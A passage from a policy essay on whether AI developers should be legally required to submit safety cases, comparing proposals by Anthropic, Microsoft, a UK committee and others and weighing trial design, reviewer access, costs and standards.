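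In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would be based on compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and a controlled pace of progress. The first three could produce most of the evidence for a safety case, but they would amount to one only if the developer also had to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

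Two other American proposals would give the government a larger role. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

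| Proposal | Who sets the limit | What form it takes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Usually the regulator | For example, a maximum yearly chance of 1,000 deaths | The regulator or a third party |
| House of Commons committee | The government, accountable to Parliament | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Independent verifiers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, if imminent | Registered evaluators |
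| Microsoft | Governments | Safety and robustness standards | The developer, third parties and government testers |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies | Hazard levels, each with its own safeguards | Independent examiners |

Like the three state laws, Anthropic's draft specifies a number of casualties but not an acceptable probability, while the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues specifies both.

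The hazard levels resemble the Safety Integrity Levels for machinery, which Adler and Klaes doubted anyone could extend to machine learning. The proposal would give the agencies six months to publish the hazard levels. That is probably enough time to agree on a scale, but showing that the safeguards listed for a level are enough would be much harder.

The American proposals may not become law soon. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has called on the industry to regulate itself.

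### What companies do without a legal duty

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released. If the reviewers are free to say no, this could catch mistakes like the small trial. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different people in the company write, review and challenge the case, and that senior managers then decide.

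But all of these people work for a company that gains from releasing the model. The company also sets its own limit, and can abandon safety cases when a competitor gets ahead.

Outside reviewers can catch things that a company's own staff miss or play down. In November, METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that the report understated how much the company's AI research had accelerated. The pace of research matters because a safety case may rely on a forecast that a model will stay below a red line for a year. That forecast may be wrong if models improve twice as fast as assumed.

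METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it assessed the acceleration. A reviewer who had read only a safety case, however well argued, could hardly have estimated it. A law that gave reviewers the safety case but not the data would leave this kind of error undiscovered.

The public could not check METR's work in full either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. Byrne raised the redactions with the Prime Minister in the same session. Anthropic may have been right to withhold the material, but a company should not decide what the regulator may read. A law could give the regulator the full safety case and require a public version without the dangerous details.

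### Is the science ready?

Buhl and colleagues expect experts to disagree about what makes a safety case adequate, and advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. They also suggest that regulators might wait to require safety cases until they can tell developers what they expect. Opponents of a legal duty can reasonably cite this.

Supporters of a safety case requirement reply that developers will improve the methods only by writing safety cases. They accept that regulators have a reason to be patient while there is no agreed way to write one. But they argue that if nobody can show that a very dangerous model is safe, the developer should not release it, even if the science needed to show this does not exist yet.

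The second point is persuasive for a model known to be dangerous, but less so for one whose danger nobody has measured well, because the duty would also keep harmless models off the market. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that a model adds less than 4 percentage points to novices' success rate. A model that makes no difference would fail more than half the time in a trial with 50 novices per group, but would pass more than 90% of the time with 550 per group. Placing the burden of proof on developers is therefore much fairer to them when good tests exist.

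A legislature could require safety cases in two stages. Developers would first submit safety cases that the regulator could criticise but not reject. After a fixed date, developers could not sell a model above a certain level of capability without a case that the regulator had accepted. Without a fixed date, the first stage could last indefinitely. A two-year first stage might have been sensible in 2024, but models that their own developers consider critically dangerous are now in use.

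### Reviewers, costs and competitors

A regulator would have to hire people who can find flaws in arguments written by some of the best-paid researchers in the world, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that expertise is concentrated in the companies. The number of cases would not be the main difficulty, because only a few companies build frontier models. If eight developers each released five models a year, the regulator would receive 40 safety cases. HSE handled about 90 offshore cases a year, though those were probably easier because engineers understood how gas explodes.

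The AI Security Institute already has many of the people Britain would need. Turning the institute into a regulator could make developers less willing to share information voluntarily, though a legal right to the information would make up for that.

The cost could also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million safety case adds 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run, but 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. The expense might lead a start-up not to build its model, but would barely affect an established company.

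The usual way to spare small developers the costs of compliance is to exempt them, as the three American state laws largely do through revenue thresholds. That works as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. If a company with little revenue can build one, a revenue threshold would exempt it despite the danger. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and to make compliance cheaper. Buhl and colleagues note that templates would reduce the paperwork. Turning good practice into rules for less advanced models, as they suggest, would also help companies that are catching up, as long as the rules don't require methods that only the largest companies can use.

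Frequent model updates would raise the cost of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues address this by including a margin in the safety case, such as the 10% of extra training in the tree above, so that the developer can change the model within that margin without redoing the case. A wide margin saves money but makes the claim harder to support, because the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet.

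### Candour and false assurance

A safety case is supposed to record what could go wrong. If the developer writes that its trial could not rule out a doubling and then releases the model, victims of an attack will have strong evidence against the developer. The developer's lawyers will therefore want the sentence removed. Buhl and colleagues' proposal to use safety cases when judging negligence would add to the pressure to leave out such admissions.

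The threat of liability can help, because a company that is afraid to publish its doubts about a model might reconsider releasing it. But it might also release the model and hide the doubts. Giving reviewers the raw results seems a better answer to this than the legal protection that carmakers have requested for their safety analyses. If reviewers can see that only 50 novices took part, the developer gains little by leaving out what that implies.

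The remaining worry is that an accepted safety case makes everyone relax, as happened with the Nimrod. A regulator's approval would probably reassure people more than a company's own statement, but much of that reassurance would be unjustified if the approval rested on a few experts' judgement about a factor of 60 million.

However, developers already rely on similar judgements. Buhl and colleagues observe that the reports companies publish with new models arguably contain an implicit argument that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Writing this argument down lets critics see how weak it is. To limit false assurance, a law could provide that acceptance of a safety case does not protect the developer from being sued, and that acceptance lapses if the evidence changes. For example, if outside testers found a prompt that made the model far more helpful to novices, the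 developer would need a new safety case to keep selling the model.

### What standards could supply now

Standards bodies could already take over some of the detail. Lee and colleagues, who include researchers at Australia's national science agency, propose reusable templates for AI safety cases that help developers combine claims, arguments and evidence of the right type. The templates build on earlier work, such as a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. They also cover problems that older industries seldom faced, such as when a company builds its product on another developer's model and that developer changes the model without telling the company.

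A shared template would make safety cases easier to compare. If every developer had to fill in the sub-claim on red lines, a reviewer could see that one company supported it with three experts and another with thirty. But a template would not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could complete every field and still accept far too much.

Lee and colleagues also describe tools for building, checking and storing safety cases. The checking tool might test whether a case fits standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but that is a management standard, and meeting it would be little evidence of whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon. The register of accepted cases seems more useful, because overseers could use it to compare systems and trace how a safety case changed between versions of a model, including whether a developer had raised a red line without announcing it.

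The trial is a good subject for a technical standard. A committee could specify the minimum number of novices, how much time they get, what help the comparison group may use, and how to report uncertainty. Companies have the most experience with such tests, so they should help write the standard. Microsoft suggests that governments build on emerging industry standards but keep authority over the requirements. Under this approach, the committee would decide how to measure the rise in the success rate, and the government would decide how large a rise is too large.

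The committee could not yet write a standard that connects the trial to the number of deaths. Until someone can, the regulator should require developers to give their own estimate, with the reasons and the range of expert opinion behind it. If three developers estimated the same risk at 1 in a thousand, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the regulator would know not to rely on any of the figures and to base its decision on a capability limit with a wide margin.
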